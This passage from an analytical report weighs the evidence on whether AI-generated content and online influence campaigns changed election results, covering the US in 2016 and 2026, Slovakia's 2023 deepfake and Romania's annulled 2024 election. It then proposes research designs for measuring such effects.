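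The study covers one platform and one part of the Russian operation, so it doesn't prove that Russian interference made no difference in 2016. Some people read it that way, but Eady and colleagues caution against doing so. Facebook told Congress that Russian posts might have reached 126 million people on its platform. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian interference probably helped Trump win, partly because the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats changed what the news media covered. A null result for Twitter posts can't settle that argument.

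Even for Twitter, the null result on voting is less informative than it looks. A randomized experiment with 1,500 people and an evenly divided vote would have a minimum detectable effect of 7.2 percentage points, or 3.2 points if earlier answers predicted votes with an R² of 0.81. Eady and colleagues couldn't assign exposure at random, so their study was probably less sensitive than such an experiment.

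About a fifth of US adults used Twitter in 2016. If Twitter users made up a fifth of the voters in Wisconsin, where Hillary Clinton lost by 0.76 points, Russian accounts would have had to switch a net 1.9 percent of those users from Clinton to Trump to decide the state. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The data on who saw the posts are stronger evidence. Strong Republicans saw the most, and the 1 percent of users who accounted for 70 percent of the exposures were only about 0.2 percent of voters. If the posts had switched all of those users from Clinton to Trump, the margin would have moved by 0.4 points, about half of what was needed to change the result in Wisconsin. Most of those users were never going to vote for Clinton. To decide the state, the posts would also have had to persuade many people who saw only a few of them among far more posts from news organizations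 and American politicians.

Eady and colleagues could measure how concentrated exposure to Russian accounts was because Twitter had identified those accounts. Nobody has a comparable list for AI-generated content in 2024, so reviewers can't say whether exposure to it was equally concentrated. Evidence that it was would rule out more possible effects on election outcomes than another survey with a null result would.

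### Whether 2024 predicts later elections

A null finding about 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of AI-made advertising, because campaigns bought almost none of it that year. According to Deck, they spent $187 million on it in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies that the 2024 total was less than about $62,000. At the rate of six votes per $1,000 found in research on television ads, that spending would have won fewer than 400 votes nationwide.

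The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made ads throughout the 2026 campaign. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports at least $19.7 million in spending on them by late May. The next count, in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), was much higher. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports the October total.

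| Date of count, 2026 | Ads identified | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | At least $137 million |

A wider search may explain some of the sevenfold increase in spending in under five months, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In May, the team followed news reports, looked for AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. By September, it was also watching for other AI visuals.

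The Wesleyan Media Project describes its totals as an undercount. In September, 69 percent of the identified ads, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no disclaimer about AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of videos had none in October. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), both directors of the project, blame a patchwork of state laws.

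If an ad has no disclaimer, the team has to learn of it from the news or the tracking firm AdImpact, or its own coders have to notice something artificial. This method is more likely to catch ads that look fake or cause a controversy. As AI tools improve, coders will probably miss a growing share of the ads made with them, so a future count could level off while the use of AI keeps rising.

Campaigns' attitudes changed as well as their spending. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to react badly. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had helped normalize the practice.

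Precautions may also have kept the 2024 numbers down. Days after the fake Biden call, US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI, as Tuquero reports. If these measures deterred people, the 2024 record reflects that deterrence and can't show what would happen if campaigns or foreign governments stopped worrying about the consequences.

Party loyalty and limited attention should still reduce the effects of AI-generated content in later elections. Evidence about how voters respond to messages therefore applies better to those elections than evidence about how many campaigns used AI or what their tools could do.

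The first assessments of the 2026 midterms again reported little effect. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) appeared nine days after the election, and the experts it quotes thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. Javaid reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses across the ballot, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

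Republicans and their allies spent $169 million on AI-generated ads, according to a research group cited in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026). Their losses show that the ads didn't overcome a bad year for the party, but not how many votes the ads won or lost. Comparing Republicans who used AI ads with those who didn't wouldn't show that either, because struggling candidates may be more willing to try something new.

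The spending was large enough to matter in individual races. Spending on the 220 ads in the October count averaged about $620,000 per ad. At six votes per $1,000, that much spending would win a net 3,700 votes, more than enough to reverse the result of a very close House race.

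## Slovakia in 2023 and Romania in 2024

Slovakia's 2023 election and Romania's 2024 presidential election are the two most often cited as cases where online manipulation changed the result. In Slovakia, the suspected cause was one fake recording. In Romania, it was a large TikTok campaign, and the Constitutional Court annulled the first round.

### The fake recording of Michal Šimečka

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The press freedom group IPI describes the fake as a still image with subtitles and poor sound that didn't seem authentic. Šimečka and Tódová denied that the conversation had taken place, and fact-checkers agreed. But Slovakia bars the media from discussing election developments just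 before a vote, which made the clip harder to rebut.

Šimečka's party lost to Smer, led by Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states flatly that the fake "swung" the election. To check that claim, we need to know how many voters heard the clip, but published figures differ. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reported that tens of thousands of people heard it. Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, refers to "millions" who heard either this clip or another fake, in which Šimečka announced plans to raise beer prices.

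About 3 million people voted, so "millions" would mean most voters. But the lower figure could be an undercount, because the clip also spread through chain emails and Telegram, where nobody can count the audience reliably.

Smer won 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a gap of 147,881 votes or 4.98 percentage points. The table shows how large a share of the voters who heard the clip would have had to be affected by it, on balance, for the clip to have put Smer in first place.

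| Voters reached | Share of all voters | If voters switched between the two parties | If the clip only changed who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 100,000 | 3.4% | 74% | Impossible |
| 300,000 | 10% | 25% | 49% |
| 1 million | 34% | 7.4% | 15% |
| 2 million | 67% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

If only 50,000 voters heard the clip, it could not have closed the gap even if it had converted all of them. With a million listeners, it could have done so in principle, but only Progressive Slovakia's supporters could switch away from the party. If those listeners were typical voters, about 20 percent would have been its supporters, and the clip would have had to move more than a third of them to Smer in two days. The real share of supporters was probably lower. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) note in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the clip appears to have circulated widely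 on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where few people would have been planning to vote for Šimečka.

The clip might instead have brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it mobilised disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because of a lack of data. To account for Smer's whole lead by raising turnout, the clip would have had to bring out more than one in five of the party's voters.

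The government's majority also depended on a closer margin than Smer's lead over the second-placed party. Smer governs with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, and together they won 79 of the 150 seats. The Slovak National Party got 5.62 percent of the vote, about 18,600 votes above the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament. Had it fallen short, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats, too few for a majority. A clip that reached 300,000 voters could have made that difference by winning the nationalists a net 6 percent of them. There is no evidence that this happened, and an attack on a liberal leader is an odd way to gain votes for one small nationalist party in particular. Still, this is a more plausible way for a clip to have changed the government than the usual theory, that it changed which party came first.

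De Nadal and Jančárik think that attributing the election result to a deepfake leaves out most of what happened. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia for more than a decade. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and many had grown tired of supporting Ukraine. These are good explanations for why Fico did well, but they don't rule out an effect from the clip, since several causes can each be large enough to decide an election.

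Some of them could have made the clip more effective. More than half the population already believed disinformation about election manipulation, and De Nadal and Jančárik write that it is "hard to imagine more fertile ground for the deepfake". They add that prominent politicians shared the clip. But people who already thought liberals rigged elections probably weren't going to vote for them anyway.

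### Why the exit polls are weak evidence

Part of the suspicion came from exit polls that showed Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead of Smer, by 23.5 percent to 21.9 in the Focus poll and 20.0 to 19.1 in the Median poll. Compared with the official result, their figures for the gap between the parties were off by about 6.6 and 5.9 points, respectively.

The difference between the exit poll and the official count can't measure the clip's effect, because exit polls question people who have already voted. If the clip persuaded someone to abandon Šimečka on Friday, that person voted for another party on Saturday and could tell the interviewer so. The poll and the count would then both include the clip's effect.

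The difference mostly reflects who answers pollsters, and how honestly. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to take part. The imbalance wouldn't have to be extreme. If 40 percent of Progressive Slovakia's voters agreed to answer and only 30 percent of Smer's did, a 5-point lead for Smer would show up in the poll as a slight lead for its rival.

### Romania's first round

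The Romanian case involved far more content and a much bigger surprise. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who ran as an independent, was polling at 5 percent months before the election, according to *TikTok in Romania* (Munger, 2024). On November 24, 2024, he came first with 22.94 percent of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, took the other place in the run-off, only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

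The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the president released intelligence notes about the campaign. On December 6, two days before the run-off and with Romanians abroad already voting, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the whole election.

### What investigators found about the campaign

There is good evidence that people coordinated to promote Georgescu. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) summarise the released documents in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate* and report that more than 25,000 TikTok accounts took part. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes a network of Telegram channels that helped Georgescu reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok.

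There is also good evidence of undeclared spending. Georgescu told the election authority that his campaign had cost nothing, which contradicted the intelligence notes. It has been harder to establish who paid. Some influencers found the work on a platform that matches them with advertisers. The organisation behind one job was "completely nowhere to be found", the researcher Catalina Goanta told Context in *How Călin Georgescu's TikTok presence rocked the Romanian election*. Police later arrested a man they accused of using money to help Georgescu, according to an article republished by ChainCatcher.

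In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money behind one influencer campaign benefiting Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party acknowledged paying for an online campaign but denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. If the report is right, a domestic party paid for at least part of what looked like a foreign operation.

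Russia's role remains disputed. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, describes Georgescu's campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" and then treats the case as proof that Russia can and will interfere in Western elections. Possible support is not enough evidence for that conclusion. In November 2026, President Nicușor Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, as reported by Popescu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan*.

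Two years after the ruling, Romania still has no comprehensive official account of who intervened, how, or on what scale, according to Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026). DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026. Georgescu is on trial, but Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) says the prosecutors' case involves a plan to turn protests violent, which he allegedly discussed after the annulment. A conviction for that wouldn't establish who paid for the TikTok campaign.

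### How much of it was AI-generated?

According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the court found that Georgescu had used "artificial intelligence" along with digital technologies that broke election law. The fuller summary of the ruling in Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025) mentions AI only twice, both times together with "digital technologies", and doesn't identify any AI-generated video, image or post.

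The words could refer to comments written with a language model for the 25,000 accounts, which would count as AI-generated content. But influencers can record videos and supporters can copy and paste comments without AI. The words could also refer to TikTok's recommendation system, since the court objected to the misuse of platforms' algorithms. That system is a form of AI, but it chooses which videos people see and doesn't make them. Romania is therefore a poor example of AI-generated content changing an election, even if the TikTok campaign as a whole did change it.

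### How many votes the campaign needed to move

Georgescu finished 347,901 votes ahead of Lasconi and 350,641 ahead of Ciolacu. To miss the run-off, he would have had to finish behind both. He would have had to lose about 351,000 votes (3.8 percent of all valid votes) if those voters had stayed at home or chosen minor candidates, or about 233,000 (2.5 percent) if they had split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu.

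Munger estimates that TikTok has 9 million users in Romania, a country of roughly 16 million adults. If users made up the same share of voters and all of them saw the campaign, it would have needed to win over between 4.5 and 6.7 percent of the users who voted to put Georgescu in the run-off. That is far above the effect of late contact in US general elections, but this contest was more like a primary, with more than a dozen candidates and a winner whom many voters had only just heard of. In primaries, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 4.5 points, with a very wide interval. An effect large enough to put Georgescu in the run-off is therefore possible, though at the high end of what campaigns usually achieve.

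His rise in the polls makes it seem easier for the TikTok campaign to have been decisive. Going from 5 to 22.94 percent meant gaining about 1.66 million votes. If the campaign produced between 14 and 21 percent of that gain, he would have missed the run-off without it. This is the best argument that the campaign mattered, and many people find it convincing.

But the 5 percent may have been wrong, since Romanian pollsters missed his victory. Views are also a poor measure of influence. If all 1.4 billion came from Romania, they would average about 156 per TikTok user, but a few enthusiasts could have watched thousands each. A candidate whose support is growing for other reasons will also attract more viewers, so we can't tell which caused the other just because views and support rose together.

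The repeat election offers some evidence that voters really wanted a nationalist candidate. Officials barred Georgescu from running, and in May 2025 the nationalist George Simion won 41 percent in the first round before losing the run-off to Dan. In the annulled election, Georgescu and Simion had together won almost 37 percent. TikTok may have affected which nationalist people voted for more than it affected how many people voted for a nationalist. The comparison is imperfect because the annulment probably angered some voters into supporting Simion, and the 2024 campaign may have had lasting effects.

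Suppose the TikTok campaign won Georgescu 150,000 votes, too few to decide whether he reached the run-off but enough to change who faced him there. If, without the campaign, 10 percent of those voters had chosen Ciolacu and 8 percent Lasconi, Ciolacu would have gained 3,000 votes on Lasconi and taken her place. Almost any campaign of this size could have changed Georgescu's opponent, but we have no way of knowing whether it helped Lasconi or Ciolacu.

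Neither these calculations nor Dobrescu's summary of the ruling estimates how many votes actually moved. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024), a report from a Bulgarian and Romanian research group, says the campaign "propelled" Georgescu to victory, and Šlerka and Stănoiu write that it "dramatically influenced" the first round. Documents about accounts and payments alone can't establish either claim. Researchers would also need to know how similar voters behaved without the campaign.

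### What a court has to find

A court doesn't have to meet that standard. The main European guidance is the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law after the Romanian ruling. It says a court should be able to annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". The threshold should still be high, requiring clearly established facts and real doubt about the result, but the Commission thinks requiring proof that the result changed would set it too high.

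This makes sense for a court, which has to decide within days and can't leave the presidency empty while researchers debate. But a court can be right to annul an election that would have come out the same way without manipulation, so an annulment isn't evidence that manipulation changed the result.

Countries differ in how likely it must be that the result changed. The Venice Commission lists Romania and Norway among those that appear to require a changed result to be more likely than not. In Austria, the breach of a rule designed to prevent manipulation is enough if the breach could have influenced the result, even when nobody shows that any manipulation took place.

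Austria's Constitutional Court applied this rule to the presidential run-off of May 2016. Alexander Van der Bellen had won by about 31,000 votes, and officials had mishandled roughly 78,000 postal votes. The court found no evidence of deliberate fraud, but the number of affected ballots was larger than the margin, so it ordered a new vote, which Van der Bellen also won.

The difference between the two standards matters a lot when the evidence is imprecise. Suppose researchers estimated that illegal campaigning had won Georgescu 150,000 votes, with a standard error of 150,000, and that he would have missed the run-off with 300,000 fewer votes. There would be roughly a 16 percent chance that the campaign put him in the run-off. That might be enough for a court that requires only that the campaign could have changed the result, but not for one that requires that it probably did.

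The Austrian court could also count the ballots at issue. No one can count the votes changed by persuasion, because a voter who has watched illegal videos still casts a valid ballot. The Venice Commission accepts that breaches of campaign rules are harder to link to a result, and asks judges to be especially open about their methods and reasoning when they try to establish that link.

The Venice Commission's report also suggests that AI-generated content will rarely be grounds for annulment by itself. Political messages are mostly protected speech, and the Commission finds it hard to see how their form or content could justify cancelling an election under current European case law. But election law can forbid hidden funding and unlabelled advertising regardless of the message. A court could therefore annul an election over secretly funded videos without deciding whether any of them were made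 with AI.

### The dispute over the annulment

Defenders of the Romanian ruling can argue that campaign finance law means little if a candidate can break it, win, and keep the result. The Venice Commission makes the same point in general terms. Georgescu claimed to have spent nothing, and the court had two days before a vote that could have made him president. Marian Enache, who led the court at the time, has since described the decision as "preventive constitutional justice" (Dobran, 2026, *Marian Enache, fostul preşedinte al CCR, explică anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

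That phrase also illustrates the critics' concern that the court acted to prevent something that might happen, when Romania's standard, as the Venice Commission describes it, concerns what probably did happen. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning" and notes that the same court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier. Lasconi, who had a good chance of becoming president, also condemned the decision.

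The procedure was also open to criticism. An article of Romania's election law allows a presidential election to be annulled if a competitor requests it and fraud could have changed the winner or the order of the candidates who can enter the run-off. The court acted without such a request, under a broad clause of the constitution, and the Venice Commission notes that the ruling didn't mention the article. The Commission says a court that acts on its own initiative has to show what evidence it relied on and why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the result. It adds that classified intelligence can't be the only basis for the decision. The Romanian intelligence notes were public by the time of the ruling, but outsiders still couldn't check much of the information behind them.

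The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH went further. The headline of its *Venice Commission* presents the claim that the annulment violated several democratic standards as a finding by the Venice Commission. The Commission did not find this, because it expressly declined to examine the facts of the case or the ruling. Readers can still compare the ruling with the standards themselves, and the critics have the stronger argument on the question of votes. The undeclared spending was serious, and a court could reasonably have thought that it might have put Georgescu in the run-off. But Dobrescu's summary gives no reasoning about how many votes the spending won, how many were needed, or why a changed result was more likely than not.

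## Research designs that would be informative

Estimating how many votes AI-generated content moved requires a comparison group, which researchers usually have to set up before the election. Six kinds of study could provide one. The table shows the groups each kind compares and the assumption it depends on most.

| Design | Groups compared | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Platform holdout | Random users whose feeds contain no labelled AI content, and other users | The labels catch most AI content |
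| Campaign holdout | Voters whom a campaign randomly leaves out of its AI calls, texts or ads, and the rest of its list | People who get the message don't pass it on to the holdout |
| Whole areas | Randomly chosen areas that get the content, and areas that don't | The content stays inside the chosen areas |
| Logging panel | Panel members who saw AI content, and similar members who didn't | Nothing unmeasured affects both what people see and how they vote |
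| Rapid survey | People with randomly chosen interview dates before and after a fake spreads | No other event changed opinions between the interviews |
| Natural experiment | People or places that gained or lost a service at different times | Without the change, both groups' votes would have moved in parallel |

### Holdouts run by platforms

In a platform holdout, a company removes labelled AI content from the feeds of randomly chosen users and lets its algorithm replace it with other content, as Meta did with political ads in 2020. The difference between how these users and the remaining users vote estimates the effect of labelled AI content on that one platform.

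Turnout would be fairly easy to measure. With a million users in each group matched to voter files, the standard error would be about 0.07 percentage points. Vote choice is harder to measure because people have to report it in surveys. To detect a 0.5-point switching effect, which would reverse a 1-point margin if every voter used the platform, a study like Meta's would need about 350,000 participants instead of 36,906. About one in 195 of the Facebook users Meta invited completed the first survey. At that rate, the company would have to invite 68 million people.

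Even that might not be enough, since AI content is only part of what people see. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that about 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. Removing such images would probably change fewer votes than removing every political ad, which had no detectable effect in 2020.

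An interval entirely below 0.5 points would favor the sceptics, at least for that platform, while one entirely above 0.5 would favor those who think AI can decide close elections. An interval from −1 to 1 would favor neither side.

The company also has to cooperate until the experiment ends. Allcott and colleagues had planned to continue theirs into December 2020, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads in early November.

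A chatbot company could run a more efficient holdout. Whenever users in a random group asked about the election, the chatbot would send them to official sources instead of answering. The company would know who in each group had asked, so researchers could compare only those users. The main difficulty is that users who get no answer can ask another chatbot.

### Holdouts run by campaigns

A campaign that uses AI to write texts or make calls can leave a random part of its list alone as a holdout and later look up who voted. The difference in turnout between the two groups estimates the intention-to-treat effect. Acronym's 2020 experiment is the obvious model. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Acronym drew its holdout, about 8 percent of all 31 million registered voters in five states, before choosing its targets. It then applied the same targeting rules to both groups, which kept them comparable.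 But it drew the holdout in six overlapping steps, so the chance of being in it differed among 18 groups of voters. A single random draw would have made the analysis much simpler.

The holdout can be small. For a list of a million people, half of whom vote, the standard error of the estimated effect on turnout is 0.10 points if half the list is held out and 0.17 points if a tenth is. If texts from strangers raise turnout by 0.22 points, as they do on average in major US elections, a campaign that holds out 100,000 supporters loses about 220 votes. Most campaigns could accept that loss, but one that expects a recount probably won't. The evidence will therefore come mostly from races that weren't very close.

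If AI calls raised turnout by 2 points among everyone on the list, a campaign could gain 2,000 votes for every 100,000 supporters it called, and the case that AI can decide elections would look much stronger. An effect of about 0.25 points, roughly what volunteers achieve at their usual contact rates, would suggest that AI only makes phone banking cheaper.

Here too, measuring persuasion requires surveys. With 20,000 respondents split evenly between the groups, and earlier answers that predict their votes with an R² of 0.81, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.3 percentage points.

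Campaigns may also want to keep the results to themselves. If they publicly register each experiment before the election, outsiders will at least know which results are missing. Foreign governments that run covert operations won't register anything, so this design can measure the effects of AI messages from ordinary campaigns but not from covert operations.

### Whole areas and real votes

Researchers can measure vote choice without surveys by assigning some areas to receive the content and others not to, then comparing official precinct results. The difference in vote share estimates the average effect of sending the content to an area, whether or not everyone there saw it. A clear effect would answer the objection that AI persuasion changes only what people tell researchers.

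In experiments that assign ads by area, the main limit on precision is the number of areas. In the Florida experiment with Facebook videos, results from earlier elections explained 84 percent of the variation in precincts' vote shares, yet the standard error was still 0.85 points. One reason is that the main analysis by Coppock and colleagues left out precincts that crossed ZIP code boundaries, so it could use only 154 of the 210 ZIP codes. Coppock and colleagues also cite a German experiment by Hager (2019), which assigned Facebook ads for the Christian Democratic Union by locality. The ads raised the party's share by an estimated 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.6 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.3 to 2.1.

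To reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, researchers would need about 18 times as many ZIP codes as the Florida study used, or roughly 72 congressional districts instead of four. A national party could do this with AI-made ads, since platforms let advertisers choose where ads run. Researchers probably couldn't test a viral deepfake this way, because nobody can confine it to one ZIP code.

If such a study ruled out an effect of half a point or more, it would support the sceptics' view of advertising but provide little evidence about chatbots. An effect of 1 or 2 points in general elections would be surprising given the earlier research and should make sceptics reconsider.

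### Panels that record what people see

Researchers can also pay people to install software that logs the content on their screens, and survey them several times during the campaign. They can then estimate how many people AI-generated content reached and whether those who saw it changed their vote intentions differently from similar people who didn't.

A panel study that uses software to record what people see would be more valuable for estimating the reach of AI content than its effect on votes. In a representative panel of 10,000 people, 10 percent of whom see a certain kind of AI content, the standard error of that share is only 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect on vote choice would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, even if panelists' earlier survey answers predicted their votes very well. That figure covers only chance error, not the bias that can arise because people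 choose much of what they see for reasons the software can't record.

An experiment inside the panel would solve this problem. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes browser extensions that researchers have built to change what a user sees in their own browser. An extension could hide AI content from a random half of the panel, but it wouldn't work inside most phone apps, where people see much of their political content. Researchers could also randomize recommendations and then check what people watched. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, included non-political creators as a placebo and used participants' YouTube watch histories.

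Even without an experiment, a panel study could test the sceptics' claim that AI-generated content mainly reaches committed partisans. If nearly all the exposure went to partisans, as it did with the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016, that claim would look right. If undecided voters saw as much of the content as anyone else, or talked to chatbots about the candidates more often, sceptics would have to rely more heavily on the claim that it doesn't persuade.

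### Surveys ready for a late deepfake

If a fake appears two days before the vote, researchers have no time to write a questionnaire, hire a polling company and get ethical approval. They would have to do this months earlier, then interview a random sample of a large panel every day. When a fake spreads, the people already scheduled for interviews the day before and the day after form comparable groups. The difference in their answers estimates the fake's average effect on the electorate, plus the effect of anything else that happened in between.

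Even then, researchers would need about 60,000 interviews over the two days to detect a half-point change in a candidate's support, assuming they had surveyed the same people earlier and those answers predicted votes with an R² of 0.81. With 20,000 interviews, they would miss the effect more than half the time.

A much smaller survey could measure how many people a fake reached. In Slovakia, a good survey of 2,000 voters could have shown within days whether tens of thousands of people or millions had heard the fake recording of Michal Šimečka. Some people claim to remember things they never heard, so the survey should also ask about a made-up recording. Allcott and colleagues similarly tested participants' knowledge by asking about plausible news events that had not happened.

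Finding that few voters saw a fake could refute the claim that it decided the election, but finding that many saw it would not prove that claim. The main obstacle to measuring this with a survey is money, because a funder would have to pay for a survey that may never run if no important fake appears.

### Outages, feature rollouts and the EU's ad withdrawal

Sometimes events create a comparison that researchers could not arrange. If a chatbot goes offline in some places for a day in the final week of a campaign, researchers can compare voters who lost access with voters who didn't. A worldwide outage would leave no second group, and even a regional one might change the vote too little to detect. Suppose 0.8 percent of voters would have asked the chatbot about the election that day, and its answers would have switched a net 5 percent of them. The outage would then change the overall vote by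 0.04 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 24.5 million people in each group.

A company may introduce AI summaries or a chatbot in some regions, languages or phone models before others, and researchers can compare how votes changed in each group. They would have to assume that votes would have changed by the same amount in every group without the feature, which is doubtful if the company starts with large cities or rich countries. Detecting an effect of half a percentage point could also take more than a thousand districts. If the company chose the order at random, which would take little effort, the rollout would be a true experiment.

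In October 2025, Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the European Union as new EU transparency rules took effect. Researchers could compare parties that had relied heavily on these ads with parties that hadn't, before and after the change. But new and populist parties may rely on online ads more than established ones do, and their support changes for many other reasons. The EU also has only a few national elections each year.

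The larger problem is that the withdrawal removed both human-made and AI-made ads and left unpaid posts in place. Hungary voted after the withdrawal, and AI-generated content still spread widely there. If parties that had depended on the ads clearly lost votes, that would be evidence that online advertising affects how people vote, but not evidence that AI-generated content does.

A researcher who compared election results between US states with and without laws on AI in elections would have little difference in exposure to AI content to work with. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied text and images from 12,977 candidates' campaigns between 2023 and 2025. They found that candidates in states with such laws used modestly less detectable AI content in federal races, but they found no such difference in state and municipal races. This isn't surprising, because the laws mostly cover only "materially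 deceptive" content.

### AI content that nobody identifies

All these designs require someone to know which content is AI-generated. Suppose a platform's labels cover 30 percent of the AI content, and labelled and unlabelled items are equally persuasive. If all the AI content moved votes by 1 percentage point, removing the labelled part would move them by only 0.3 points, and researchers would need about 11 times as many people to detect the smaller effect. The unlabelled items may also be more persuasive, since people have less reason to doubt them.

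Detection software can identify only some AI-generated content. Gueorguieva and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 70 tokens (the short pieces of words that language models process) because their detector can't classify them, and many social media posts are that short. They also warn that detectors wrongly flag some human writing and that accuracy varies with the kind of text. Spending records don't reliably show AI use either, because campaigns may report AI software together with other technology and may use free tools that leave no record.

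Campaign holdouts avoid most of this problem because the campaign knows how it made each message. For other designs, researchers could check a random sample of items by hand to estimate how much AI-generated content the labels miss, though human coders will miss some too.

### Spillover, news coverage and replacement

People talk to each other, so a message sent to one group of voters can also influence the comparison group. In Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment, a simple comparison of users who did and didn't get the message would have missed the votes gained through friends, which made up more than four-fifths of the estimated total. This spillover can also make an effect look too large. If recipients warn friends in the comparison group that a clip is fake, and those friends turn against the candidate it was meant to help, the gap between the groups will exaggerate the clip's benefit to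 the candidate.

To measure spillover, researchers can send the message to a random half of the people in some areas and to nobody in others. If people who weren't sent the message vote differently in the two kinds of areas, the message has spread. But this design requires many areas, and online friendships often cross their boundaries.

News coverage is harder to handle because it can reach everyone. For example, a fake might raise its candidate's support by 2 points among the 10 percent of voters who see it, while reports about the hoax lower that support by half a point among all voters. An experiment that kept the fake from some people would correctly find a 2-point effect on those who saw it, but it would miss the effect of the coverage, which also reached the comparison group. The fake's overall effect would be a loss of 0.3 points. A rapid survey would include the effect of the coverage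 because it compares the whole electorate before and after the fake appears.

Removing one message also frees space for another. When Meta removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, 38 percent of political ads should have remained, or just under 9 of the usual 23 a week. Users saw 10 because other political ads filled some of the space. In an AI holdout, human-made attacks on the same candidate could similarly replace AI-generated ones, and the experiment would then measure the effect of swapping one attack for another.

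A campaign that loses its AI tools can also replace them by hiring writers and callers. No holdout measures this substitution, because the campaign keeps its tools and its budget. This doesn't affect judgments about whether the content changed a result, but it is a major limitation when predicting what a ban would do.

### Separating the message from the fact that AI made it

To measure what AI itself contributed, researchers have to add a group that gets a human-written text. Suppose the AI text raises turnout by 0.30 points and the human one by 0.22. AI's contribution is the difference of 0.08 points, and detecting it takes about 14 times as many people as detecting the whole 0.30-point effect. Few campaigns have lists that long, so this question may remain unanswered for ordinary texts and ads.

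Knowing that AI made a message could also change its effect, whatever the message says. Researchers can isolate this by varying only how the source is described. Chen and colleagues had their chatbots introduce themselves as either human or AI, and after five weeks the estimated difference was still only 0.018 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.038. In their study of how voters judge campaign contact, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch independently varied whether a human or an AI made the contact and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. This let them separate dislike of AI from dislike of persuasion. A campaign could likewise vary a text's source and disclosure label independently, then look up who voted.

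### Experimenting in a live election

An election experiment can affect people who never agreed to take part, because the result applies to everyone. Suppose researchers had sent a persuasive message to 10,000 voters in Minnesota's 1st District, and a net 160 of them had switched from one candidate to the other. The margin would have moved by 320 votes, more than the winner's lead of 317, and nobody could have known beforehand that the race would be so close.

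Researchers can reduce this risk by working in safe seats, spreading a study thinly over many districts, or giving equal numbers of people messages for each side. Each precaution has a drawback. For example, we may learn little about competitive seats from studying safe ones. A holdout, which withholds a campaign's planned messages from some people, is easier to justify because the researchers add no persuasion of their own. It can still change a result by depriving the campaign of votes, but the campaign has accepted that risk.

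Sending voters a deepfake they might believe is much harder to defend, even if researchers tell them the truth later. Some would vote before the correction arrived, and some would share the clip. Researchers can study a fake that others have released by sending corrections to a random group of voters, but this measures the effect of the correction, which may not fully undo the fake's effect.

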